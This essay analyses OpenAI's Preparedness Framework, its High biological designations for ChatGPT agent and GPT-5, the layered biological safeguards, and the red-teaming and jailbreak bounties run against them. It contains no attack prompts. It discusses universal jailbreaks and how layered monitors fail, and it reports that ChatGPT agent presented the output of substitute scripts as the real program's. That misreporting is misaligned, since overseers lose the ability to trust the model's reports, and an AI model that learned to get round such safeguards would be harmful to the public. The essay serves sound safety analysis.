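# OpenAI's bio bug bounties and its High biological capability designation

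## What the Preparedness Framework requires of a High-capability model

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for AI models that could help someone cause harm on a very large scale. When OpenAI designates a model as High in biological and chemical capability, the policy requires the company to build safeguards and judge them sufficient before releasing the model. OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and after each launch it offered vetted researchers up to $25,000 for a way to bypass the safeguards.

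Those researchers were looking for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak may work on one question and fail on the next, whereas a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. In OpenAI's biological bounties, a universal jailbreak is one prompt that gets the model to answer every question in a set. Red teaming means making authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards so that its owner can find and fix the weak points. A bug bounty pays outsiders by result to do some of that work, as software companies have long done for security flaws. OpenAI's public *Safety Bug Bounty* covers safety problems but excludes jailbreaks. The bio bug bounty is a separate, invitation-only programme that pays only for jailbreaks.

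### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI first set out its policy in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* dated 15 April 2025, governed both 2025 launches. It covers only "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms under other policies.

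OpenAI tracks three categories of capability under the Framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. Broadly, a High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and a Critical model creates an unprecedented one. OpenAI dropped the older "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in how it ran the process.

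For biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. Most of the work in that definition is done by its qualifiers:

- A "novice" is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, which is rather more than a member of the public picked at random.
- The help has to be counterfactual. OpenAI compares it with what the same person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.
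- The threat is a known one. The risk OpenAI has in mind is more frequent attacks by non-state groups using agents that already exist.

The improvement in an inexperienced person's performance that comes from using the model is usually called novice uplift. It is hard to measure because nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment, and tests of the model alone don't show how well a novice would perform with its help.

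The Critical threshold is much higher. A model reaches it if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that US health authorities place in their most serious class, or if it could carry out the whole production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat through connected equipment without human involvement. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It may continue developing a High model with security controls in place, but may not release it externally without safeguards against misuse.

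The category covers both biology and chemistry, but the tests are mostly biological. OpenAI says in a footnote that biological threats are potentially more severe, so it prioritises biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for the whole category. It still promises safeguards against both. Prioritising biology seems defensible, but a "biological and chemical" designation may rest on no chemical evidence, and a model unusually strong in chemistry alone could fail to be designated High.

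### From test scores to a release decision

The procedure starts with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, on every model the Framework covers. They measure proxies for a capability threshold, such as whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers are supposed to draw out as much capability as a determined attacker could, so they use the model's strongest settings, the best supporting software they have, and a version that almost never refuses, which may be a separate "helpful-only" model trained not to refuse. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model after its release.

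Whether a score passes the threshold for High can depend on how testers count refusals. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports results for GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI supplies only to organisations it approves. On one test of hazardous biological knowledge, where the indicative threshold for High is 80%, the model refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3% with no credit for refusals. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to allow for knowledge that safety training may be hiding, and this adjusted score was 85.0%. With the adjustment, the model passed the High threshold on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept it at High.

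Slower studies, called deep dives, check whether the automated tests measure the right thing. They can include red teaming by human experts, consultations, assessments by outside evaluators, and wet-lab studies, in which people do physical laboratory work. Staff compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across OpenAI. The SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive first.

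The SAG uses what the Framework describes as holistic judgment, which includes how far it trusts the tests themselves, so no score automatically determines whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document for Californian and European law, explains more explicitly that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not show that it has. It adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A designation is therefore a decision about how to treat a model, and it can come well before proof. This fits OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, which rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how much protection is enough.

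Once a model is designated High, OpenAI prepares a second document, the Safeguards Report. For each plausible way the model could lead to severe harm, OpenAI chooses safeguards, a method of measuring how well they work, and a level of effectiveness they must reach. The report maps the dangers to the safeguards, gives the evidence on effectiveness, estimates the remaining risk and notes the limits of its information. OpenAI can reuse safeguards across launches and expects most launches to need few new ones.

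The SAG reads the two reports together and weighs how much risk other companies' models already create. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. If another developer releases a High-capability model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its requirements if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than that developer.

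The SAG makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can reject the SAG's advice or decide without its participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The board of directors oversees leadership and can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

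Only the board can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, and the people who study the evidence most closely have no veto. How much that matters probably depends on how often leadership and the SAG disagree, but the Framework does not require OpenAI to publish the SAG's recommendations. OpenAI promises in the Framework to publish its reasoning for major releases and, for models above High, information about the safeguards, though it may redact either.

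### Three ways to argue that misuse is contained

In Appendix C.1, OpenAI names three claims about malicious users that could persuade the SAG that the safeguards are good enough, and lists evidence that could support each one.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence listed |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users cannot get the dangerous help, for instance because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks | Automated and expert red teaming, measured by success for the resources spent; how common jailbreaks were in past deployments; results from public jailbreak bounties and from jailbreak benchmarks |
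| Usage monitoring | If the model does help, automated and human monitors stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Red teaming of each monitoring and review mechanism; response times and past performance of the human teams; time taken to patch a newly known jailbreak; how many accounts red-teamers can create undetected |
| Trust-based access | The people who get access will not use it to cause severe harm | Release to gradually wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse |

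OpenAI has to address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of these claims. Trust-based access suits a product like GPT-Rosalind-6, whose customers OpenAI screens. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes a separate section on it among the safeguards. OpenAI can rely on it much less for a model that anyone with a ChatGPT account can use, so most of the case has to rest on robustness and monitoring.

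The first row of the list includes "results from public jailbreak bounties" as one possible measure of robustness, alongside red teaming and benchmarks. An invitation-based bounty is only loosely "public", but it produces the same kind of evidence. The speed of a fix belongs under usage monitoring. A researcher who wins a bounty therefore weakens the claim of robustness, but OpenAI can produce evidence for the claim about monitoring by patching quickly. The win would not by itself show that the safeguards as a whole had failed, since monitoring might still have caught a real attacker using the same prompt. An unclaimed prize is also limited evidence, because it doesn't show whether the monitors work.

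The SAG weighs the Safeguards Report before release, so a bounty that opens after release comes too late to inform that decision. Its results can count towards the next model's report as part of the historical record. They can also prompt a review of the current model, because OpenAI commits to validating any reasonable evidence it finds that safeguards are not working as expected, and to reassessing whether they are sufficient. The SAG can use a fast track in urgent cases. But the Framework sets no deadline for an ordinary review and does not specify which findings would oblige OpenAI to restrict or withdraw a model.

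The Preparedness Framework permits a bounty for biological jailbreaks but does not require one. OpenAI describes the examples in Appendix C as illustrative, not a definitive list of what it will do for a given launch. Under Section 5.2, OpenAI will work with third parties to stress-test safeguards if it deems that a deployment warrants this and if high-quality testing is available. It "may" seek such testing in particular for models above High. The closest provision to a bounty requirement is in Appendix C.3, on security controls, which lists encouraging security research through bug bounty programmes among the practices for High models. These practices concern flaws in OpenAI's corporate, research and product systems, so a programme that never paid for a jailbreak would satisfy the wording.

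The framework's requirements are loose for safeguards in general, not only for bounties. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch judged version 2 better structured than its predecessor but objected that the safeguard sections give no level of assurance, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". That objection looks right, because the text requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but lets OpenAI decide case by case what is sufficient and which measurements count. The framework does firmly require that someone make the case for a High model's safeguards, and that leadership accept it, before OpenAI releases the model.

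### Revisions since April 2025

The Framework's written requirements for biology and outside testing seem to have changed little. OpenAI promised to review the Framework at least once a year, and in August 2026 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The pressure for it came from cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited a break-in by the company's own models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and signs that its coming model Astra might be Critical in that area. The post does not mention biological thresholds, and it says about outsiders only that OpenAI intends to involve external organisations.

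In Version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the Framework before any model reached Critical, but on 1 September it designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity under the existing version, in *Path to Astra*. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 text for a newer model, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. The companion document of May 2026 repeats the High and Critical biological definitions almost word for word and still makes outside stress testing optional, using the word "may". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still groups its biological evaluations under those two levels.

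OpenAI has sometimes done more than the framework requires. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests of the model before launch. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported four days later that an early variant, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused the requests in one of the benchmarks. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection, and OpenAI had more than a week to address it before the release on 17 November.

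## Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High

On 18 June 2025, a month before its first High designation in biology, OpenAI said in a post on future biological capabilities that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold. It said o3, its main reasoning model at the time, was still below the threshold. OpenAI had already given o3 early versions of the safeguards it was planning for High models. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination.

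OpenAI conceded in the June post that its assessments cannot definitively predict misuse and rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from information to a weapon. It said it was investing in laboratory studies of novices working on harmless proxy tasks but did not intend to wait for the results before building safeguards. So the evidence it published in July and August consisted of test scores and expert opinion.

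### What the tests of ChatGPT agent found

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3. It mainly added the ability to research across many web pages, operate a browser, run code and connect to a user's files. A browser complicates testing because a model may look up an answer that the testers wanted it to work out. OpenAI calls this contamination, and it can make a model seem more capable than it is.

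OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the document on testing and safeguards that accompanied the launch on 17 July, gives results for four written tests:

- **Long-form questions** covered sensitive information from five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and used another of its models to grade the answers. ChatGPT agent and a browsing version of o3 both scored above 20% at every stage.
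- **Virology troubleshooting** used 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, although every model, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%.
- **ProtocolQA** asked models to find and fix errors that the testers had planted in published laboratory procedures. ChatGPT agent was the best of the models on these 108 questions, but it scored below the 42% of the median expert in a group of 19 PhD scientists, and further below their consensus score of 54%.
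- **Tacit knowledge** questions asked for things people usually learn by doing the work or by knowing whom to ask. Every model beat the 63% of an expert at the 80th percentile, and none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

OpenAI had earlier reported that a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing scored 43% on ProtocolQA, one percentage point above the median expert. It lowered the figure in July after removing more contamination. A model's standing relative to the experts can evidently depend on how carefully testers remove contamination from the results.

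None of this shows a large difference between ChatGPT agent and o3. The clearest difference came from SecureBio, where eight staff members tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent through the ChatGPT interface. They chose questions that o3 usually got wrong, to see whether ChatGPT agent could answer them. Ten of these questions came from World-Class Biology, a very hard benchmark, and required searching the literature, sometimes for a fact that appears in only one publication. ChatGPT agent answered four of the ten correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

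That is a real gain, but the test was very small. A model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get four or more right about one time in twenty. Choosing questions that o3 tends to fail also gives any other model some advantage. But SecureBio chose 15 hard virology questions in much the same way, and ChatGPT agent failed those just as o3 had. These results fit SecureBio's interpretation that ChatGPT agent performed at about o3's level except on tasks that rewarded finding and combining many sources.

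Other parts of SecureBio's assessment are harder to interpret. During two of the benchmarks, ChatGPT agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. In a task that required specialist design software, it failed to install the program, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real program's. Its performance on a DNA design exercise was nearly perfect. Two virologists who spent about ten hours trying to get hazardous help found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models and could handle several related requests at once, which made the path to harm clearer.

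OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to a subject expert on knowledge and troubleshooting questions but was less reliable at operating tools. The experts thought it could substantially help some users, particularly graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They expected an undergraduate with some biology to still need practical skill and judgement, partly because the model made errors that could waste months of even a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. They were most worried about resourceful, persistent novices.

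These last findings come closest to addressing the question in the threshold, and they are experts' guesses about novices. OpenAI did give novices a quiz, but they used the safeguarded product, so the results bear on its safeguards. A separate exercise with Signature Science, a national security contractor, tested whether the model could help design new threats and found no significant uplift beyond existing resources. That result is relevant mainly to the Critical threshold, since High concerns threats that already exist.

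### The argument from accumulated gains

OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution, acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of recent improvements could push a model over the threshold even though each one might look minor.

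The Framework's baseline is tools from 2021, so all the small increases since then should count. If a company compared each model only with the previous one, it could honestly report a small increase every time and never notice that it had crossed the High threshold.

The argument can't establish which model crossed the line. OpenAI could have used it to justify designating o3 or waiting for one more release. I think the decision makes sense only if designating a model too late is worse than designating it too early. When OpenAI acts too early, it pays for extra safeguards and some biologists get less detailed answers, but the harm from acting too late may be irreversible. Given weak evidence in either direction, that seems a good reason to act early.

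An outsider can infer from the designation that OpenAI was no longer confident that ChatGPT agent fell short of High. The designation is poor evidence that a novice could use the product to make a biological weapon, and OpenAI never claimed to have shown that one could.

### GPT-5 and organisational readiness

Three weeks later OpenAI also designated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within the GPT-5 system, as High. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 7 August, again said that the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, and that the model remained on the cusp of it. But OpenAI's primary motive this time was "organizational readiness" for future updates to gpt-5-thinking, which might be more capable. With ChatGPT agent, the emphasis had been on what the model might already be able to do.

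The test results help to explain the change, because they show almost no progress over o3. SecureBio ran each of its fixed benchmarks ten times and reported these averages:

| Benchmark | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 46.0% | 44.8% | Not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
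| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

On SecureBio's longer tasks, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 did slightly worse than o3's on two, slightly better on one and nearly the same on another. Results on OpenAI's own tests were similarly mixed. ChatGPT agent still had the best score on ProtocolQA, and o3 had the best on tacit knowledge. GPT-5 led on a new test, TroubleshootingBench, one percentage point ahead of o3. OpenAI built that test from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, with three questions on each, so contamination should be less of a problem.

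In SecureBio's results, GPT-5's helpful-only version scored 42.9% on the human pathogen test, more than ten points below the ordinary version, even though a helpful-only model should reveal capability that refusals would otherwise hide. SecureBio labelled the two versions with different July dates, so they may have differed in other ways. Training the model not to refuse may also have made it somewhat worse at biology. In either case, the helpful-only score was not a reliable estimate of the most the model could do.

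OpenAI kept o3 below High and later treated GPT-5 as High, although SecureBio measured the two models as about equally capable. These decisions would be inconsistent if the designation depended only on measured capability. The benchmarks could have missed an important difference between the models, but OpenAI did not base its decision on such a difference.

More likely, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High because it had changed how it handled models near the threshold. It already had safeguards for High models from the launch of ChatGPT agent, and applying them to GPT-5 was presumably easier than building them from scratch. Treating GPT-5 as High also meant that protections would already be in place if a later update crossed the threshold. OpenAI applied the designation whether or not GPT-5 used extra parallel computation, which can raise some scores.

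This is a sensible way to run a launch, but it makes the designation less informative. Someone who knew only that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High and o3 as not High would reasonably infer a jump in biological capability, but the measurements show no such jump. The difference in protection may also have been smaller than the labels imply, because o3 already had early versions of the safeguards. Still, the precautionary case for GPT-5 seems to apply to o3 as well, and OpenAI did not explain in the GPT-5 card why o3 should keep its lower classification.

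### How many novices does a High model have to help?

Part of the difficulty is that the threshold requires "meaningful" assistance to novices but does not specify how many of them must benefit, or by how much. The wording could cover a model that helps one exceptionally determined person in ten thousand to succeed, as well as a far more capable one that makes success likely for most people with basic training.

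The number matters because it determines what would count as evidence. A laboratory trial with a hundred or so volunteers might show whether a model helps a typical novice, but it would almost certainly miss an effect confined to one person in ten thousand. Such a rare effect could still matter a great deal if many people have access to the model and a single success could kill thousands. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent seem to have had a similar case in mind when they worried about the persistent novice.

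The usual benchmarks don't settle whether a model could help a novice either. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of a group of 12. This tests whether the model knows what an expert knows, but a novice also has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the work by hand.

Under the Framework, OpenAI relies on holistic judgement, which deals well with bad measurements. The SAG can discount benchmark scores if ChatGPT agent malfunctioned during the test, or give less weight to a result that may reflect contamination. This would be harder with a rigid cut-off.

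But judgement about the evidence doesn't settle which novice the threshold refers to. Two members of the SAG could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a model is High, because one is thinking of the average novice and the other of the most capable one in a large population. The Framework gives them no way to resolve this. It also gives outsiders no way to tell whether OpenAI is applying the same standard to each model, which would have been useful to know for o3 and GPT-5.

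### A laboratory trial with novices

Better evidence about typical novices arrived in February 2026, too late to inform either designation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other could use both the internet and leading AI models. This comparison is fairly close to the Framework's, which uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

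The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. AI users also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

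Hong and colleagues then combined the results in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a modest hindrance, no effect or a substantial benefit, though a benefit is most likely. An effect much larger than 2.6 times looks unlikely for the average participant.

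The trial's designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. So few participants did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The headline result is therefore weak evidence that AI gives no help at all, and the trial provides almost no evidence about rare, highly capable novices.

The study does suggest that a model can outscore specialists on written questions and still be much less useful to a beginner at the bench. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and on the cloning task the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent had warned about such errors.

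The trial did not directly test either designated model. When it began in late June 2025, participants could use OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4-series models, along with Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 series. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and ChatGPT agent is not on the researchers' list. The models ran without safety classifiers, so separate filters on hazardous biology should not explain the low success rates. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. The researchers caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

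The Frontier Model Forum (an AI industry body), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and the researchers thank staff at OpenAI and other AI companies for help with design and operations. AI companies might well welcome a finding of little uplift, but I doubt the funding explains the result, because the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

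The trial supports OpenAI's admission that it lacked definitive evidence. It doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, because the uncertainty OpenAI cited remained after the largest public experiment of its kind.

### How OpenAI has classified later models

In 2026 High became the usual biological classification for OpenAI's new models, including some of its cheaper ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, applies it to all three models in that family: the flagship Sol, the lower-cost Terra, and Luna, which is the fastest and most cost-efficient. In August OpenAI also classified updated versions of Sol and Luna as High.

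OpenAI used firmer language for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a specialist model it had trained further for biology, than it had used in 2025. It reported that the model "met our threshold for High capability" in its evaluations and fell below Critical. This is a stronger claim than saying that a model is on the cusp, but it refers to test results and does not necessarily mean that anyone had measured how novices performed with the model.

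Test scores also seem to support OpenAI's expectation in 2025 that later models would be more capable. On SecureBio's World Class Biology benchmark, GPT-5 scored 47.6% in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, the flagship of September 2026, scored 59.2%. OpenAI had corrected the Astra score because an earlier figure benefited from web search, as Infobae reported. If the benchmark stayed the same, the gain from GPT-5 to Astra is more than three times the gap between o3 and GPT-5.

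The newer scores still depend heavily on how often a model refuses to answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 uses the same weights as Astra but refuses fewer biological questions. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on the hazardous-knowledge test. Infobae reports that it scored 63.3% with no credit for refusals, 15 points below GPT-Rosalind-6.

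## The safeguards and how they were tested before release

OpenAI built its biological safeguards on the expectation that someone who wanted to cause mass harm would need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months. It formed this expectation by working with outside specialists in biosecurity and virology to map the stages an attacker would have to get through and the points at which a model could help. OpenAI concentrated on steps that most kinds of attacker have to complete and where AI could make a large difference.

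The threat model covers a trained expert who wants help with a known biological threat, as well as the novice in the definition of High capability. OpenAI planned for experts before launch because its advisers were worried about them.

### Why a reusable jailbreak matters more than one bad answer

An attacker whose plan takes months gains little from a single harmful answer. They still need help with later steps and have to get past the safeguards again each time, and every failed attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account. A universal jailbreak removes most of that difficulty because the attacker has to find it only once. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares it to a "recipe" that an attacker can keep using. Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

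*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on safeguards at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, includes a simple model in which safeguards could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude when a task has many steps. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. A universal jailbreak violates the independence assumption, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards at one step can probably do so at the others.

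The argument is weaker for experts. Someone who already has most of the skills may be stuck on only one or two problems, so a single good answer could be enough. OpenAI's safeguards are also meant to stop single answers, but the company describes preventing universal jailbreaks as the core of its work.

### The layers and their scores

OpenAI sorts sensitive biological content into three categories. Weaponisation content is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use content is detailed help that a vaccine researcher might want but an attacker could misuse. Low-risk dual-use content is general explanation that would not equip anyone to do laboratory work.

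As the first layer of protection, OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse every request for weaponisation help and to answer dual-use questions only in general terms. Next, a fast topic classifier checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, the classifier passes it to a reasoning monitor, a slower model that works out which category the content belongs to and blocks anything too dangerous to show. These filters run on all the product's traffic and check the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer.

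OpenAI also scans conversations for users who are trying to create a biological threat. It uses automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, to identify and ban them. It may notify the police in extreme cases. It also has measures to catch people who use several accounts.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it was still building a trusted access programme that would give vetted organisations in fields such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use questions. The model would still refuse weaponisation requests. The programme would let OpenAI keep the public version very cautious without shutting out legitimate researchers, but safety would depend partly on how well those organisations controlled their own access.

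OpenAI published these scores for ChatGPT agent's automatic layers:

| Layer | Measure | Score | Test material |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Refusal training | Share of safe responses | 0.879 | Hard prompts from red-teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs |
| Refusal training | Share of safe responses | 0.969 | Risky and borderline prompts resembling real use |
| Topic classifier | Recall | 0.960 | Prompts and answers resembling ordinary traffic |
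| Reasoning monitor | Recall | 0.838 | Jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed, and borderline cases |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's cut-off to catch at least 95% of biological content, so its high recall (the proportion of relevant material it catches) is partly a design choice. The monitor had a harder test and missed about 16% of the dangerous material. About 35% of what it flagged was not dangerous, but OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to catch more dangerous material.

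On the hard prompts, OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with o4-mini, which gave safe responses 77.9% of the time. The GPT-5 system card later reported 82.9% on the same test set for o3, which is more closely related to the agent. The agent's improvement over o3 is half its improvement over o4-mini.

### What happens if the scores are multiplied

As an illustration, suppose that the layers fail independently of one another. Refusal training alone fails on 12.1% of the hard prompts. To stop one of those answers, the classifier has to recognise it as biology and the monitor has to recognise it as dangerous. Both succeed about 80% of the time (0.960 × 0.838), so the share of hard prompts that get a dangerous answer past all three layers is

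0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024, or about 2.4%.

This is not a reliable estimate of the real failure rate, because OpenAI tested each layer on different material and its scores don't measure how well the monitor handles the answers that get past the model's training. The filters also check a conversation at several points, which could make the true rate lower.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten protections that each fail 10% of the time in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If the protections fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the overall failure rate stays at 10%. In the OpenAI example, complete overlap would raise the rate from 2.4% to 12.1%.

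Some overlap seems likely because OpenAI used the same categories to train the model and to build the filters. If it wrongly classed some dangerous content as harmless, both could let that content through. Attackers also deliberately look for ways to make every layer fail together, which is what a universal jailbreak of the whole system does. An average over many prompts can hide such a jailbreak, since the average could be 2.4% even if one method worked nearly every time.

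The time attackers need may therefore be a better measure than the share of prompts that get through. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving red-teamers a representative set of harmful requests and recording how many each person gets the model to fulfil within a given time. The developer would add time for each account ban and then estimate how many would-be attackers would persist that long. That last estimate depends heavily on expert judgement, but the approach at least measures persistence, which is the focus of OpenAI's threat model.

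### Red teaming ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had explained in June that biological red teaming is difficult to staff because most people who are good at breaking safeguards can't judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and most biologists have little practice at breaking safeguards. OpenAI planned to use both groups and to pair them for the most sophisticated tests.

For its main expert campaign on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI recruited 16 people with biosafety-relevant PhDs who had taken part in its earlier biosafety red teams. They used a pre-release version with early forms of the filters and made 179 submissions. They considered 110 unsafe and sent in the other 69 for review, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk threshold. OpenAI says that before release it either fixed the problem in each of the 16 or decided on review that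 the content was allowed, so there may have been fewer than 16 real failures. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the campaign took.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of safeguards but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It still judged ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable way.

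Over four rounds of testing and patching, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven and would give UK AISI the updated system for more testing. The July card includes no retest results to confirm the fixes.

UK AISI tested the safeguards with advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy, use models with some guardrails removed, and work with account bans switched off. Testing began in May and continued through the GPT-5 launch in August, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end of that period, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI also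 reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before.

That is encouraging, but the strength of the final system remains uncertain. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* judged the safeguards "moderately robust" and pointed out that once OpenAI had fixed the problems the red-teamers found, the published results didn't show how hard it would be to find new ones. OpenAI also used the same set of UK AISI's jailbreaks to improve the monitor and to test it, so good scores on that set may not carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

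OpenAI tested account bans by sending two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. All the red-teamers active on those days entered the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. OpenAI did not report how quickly this happened or whether anyone then tried to return. AI Lab Watch expects that banned users could simply switch accounts. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing this by asking a separate red team to get around the identity checks.

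### The novice quiz

OpenAI also tested whether the safeguarded product helped people without biological training answer questions about creating a threat. After checking the method with experienced red-teamers, it hired contractors from other scientific and technical fields. The contractors had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent, then took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions each, one with search engines but no AI and the other with the agent.

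| Topic | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with ChatGPT agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, defined as an average improvement of 0.6 standard deviations. The results count against an effect of that size, but the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The abrin scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about 15, based on a rough calculation from OpenAI's margins of error.

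The quiz is also a poor match for the threat model, because participants had an hour with the product, while OpenAI expects an attacker to persist for weeks or months. OpenAI still cited the result as evidence that users were unlikely to piece together dangerous help across sessions. It made the same argument for GPT-5 without reporting a new quiz.

### What OpenAI reused and added for GPT-5

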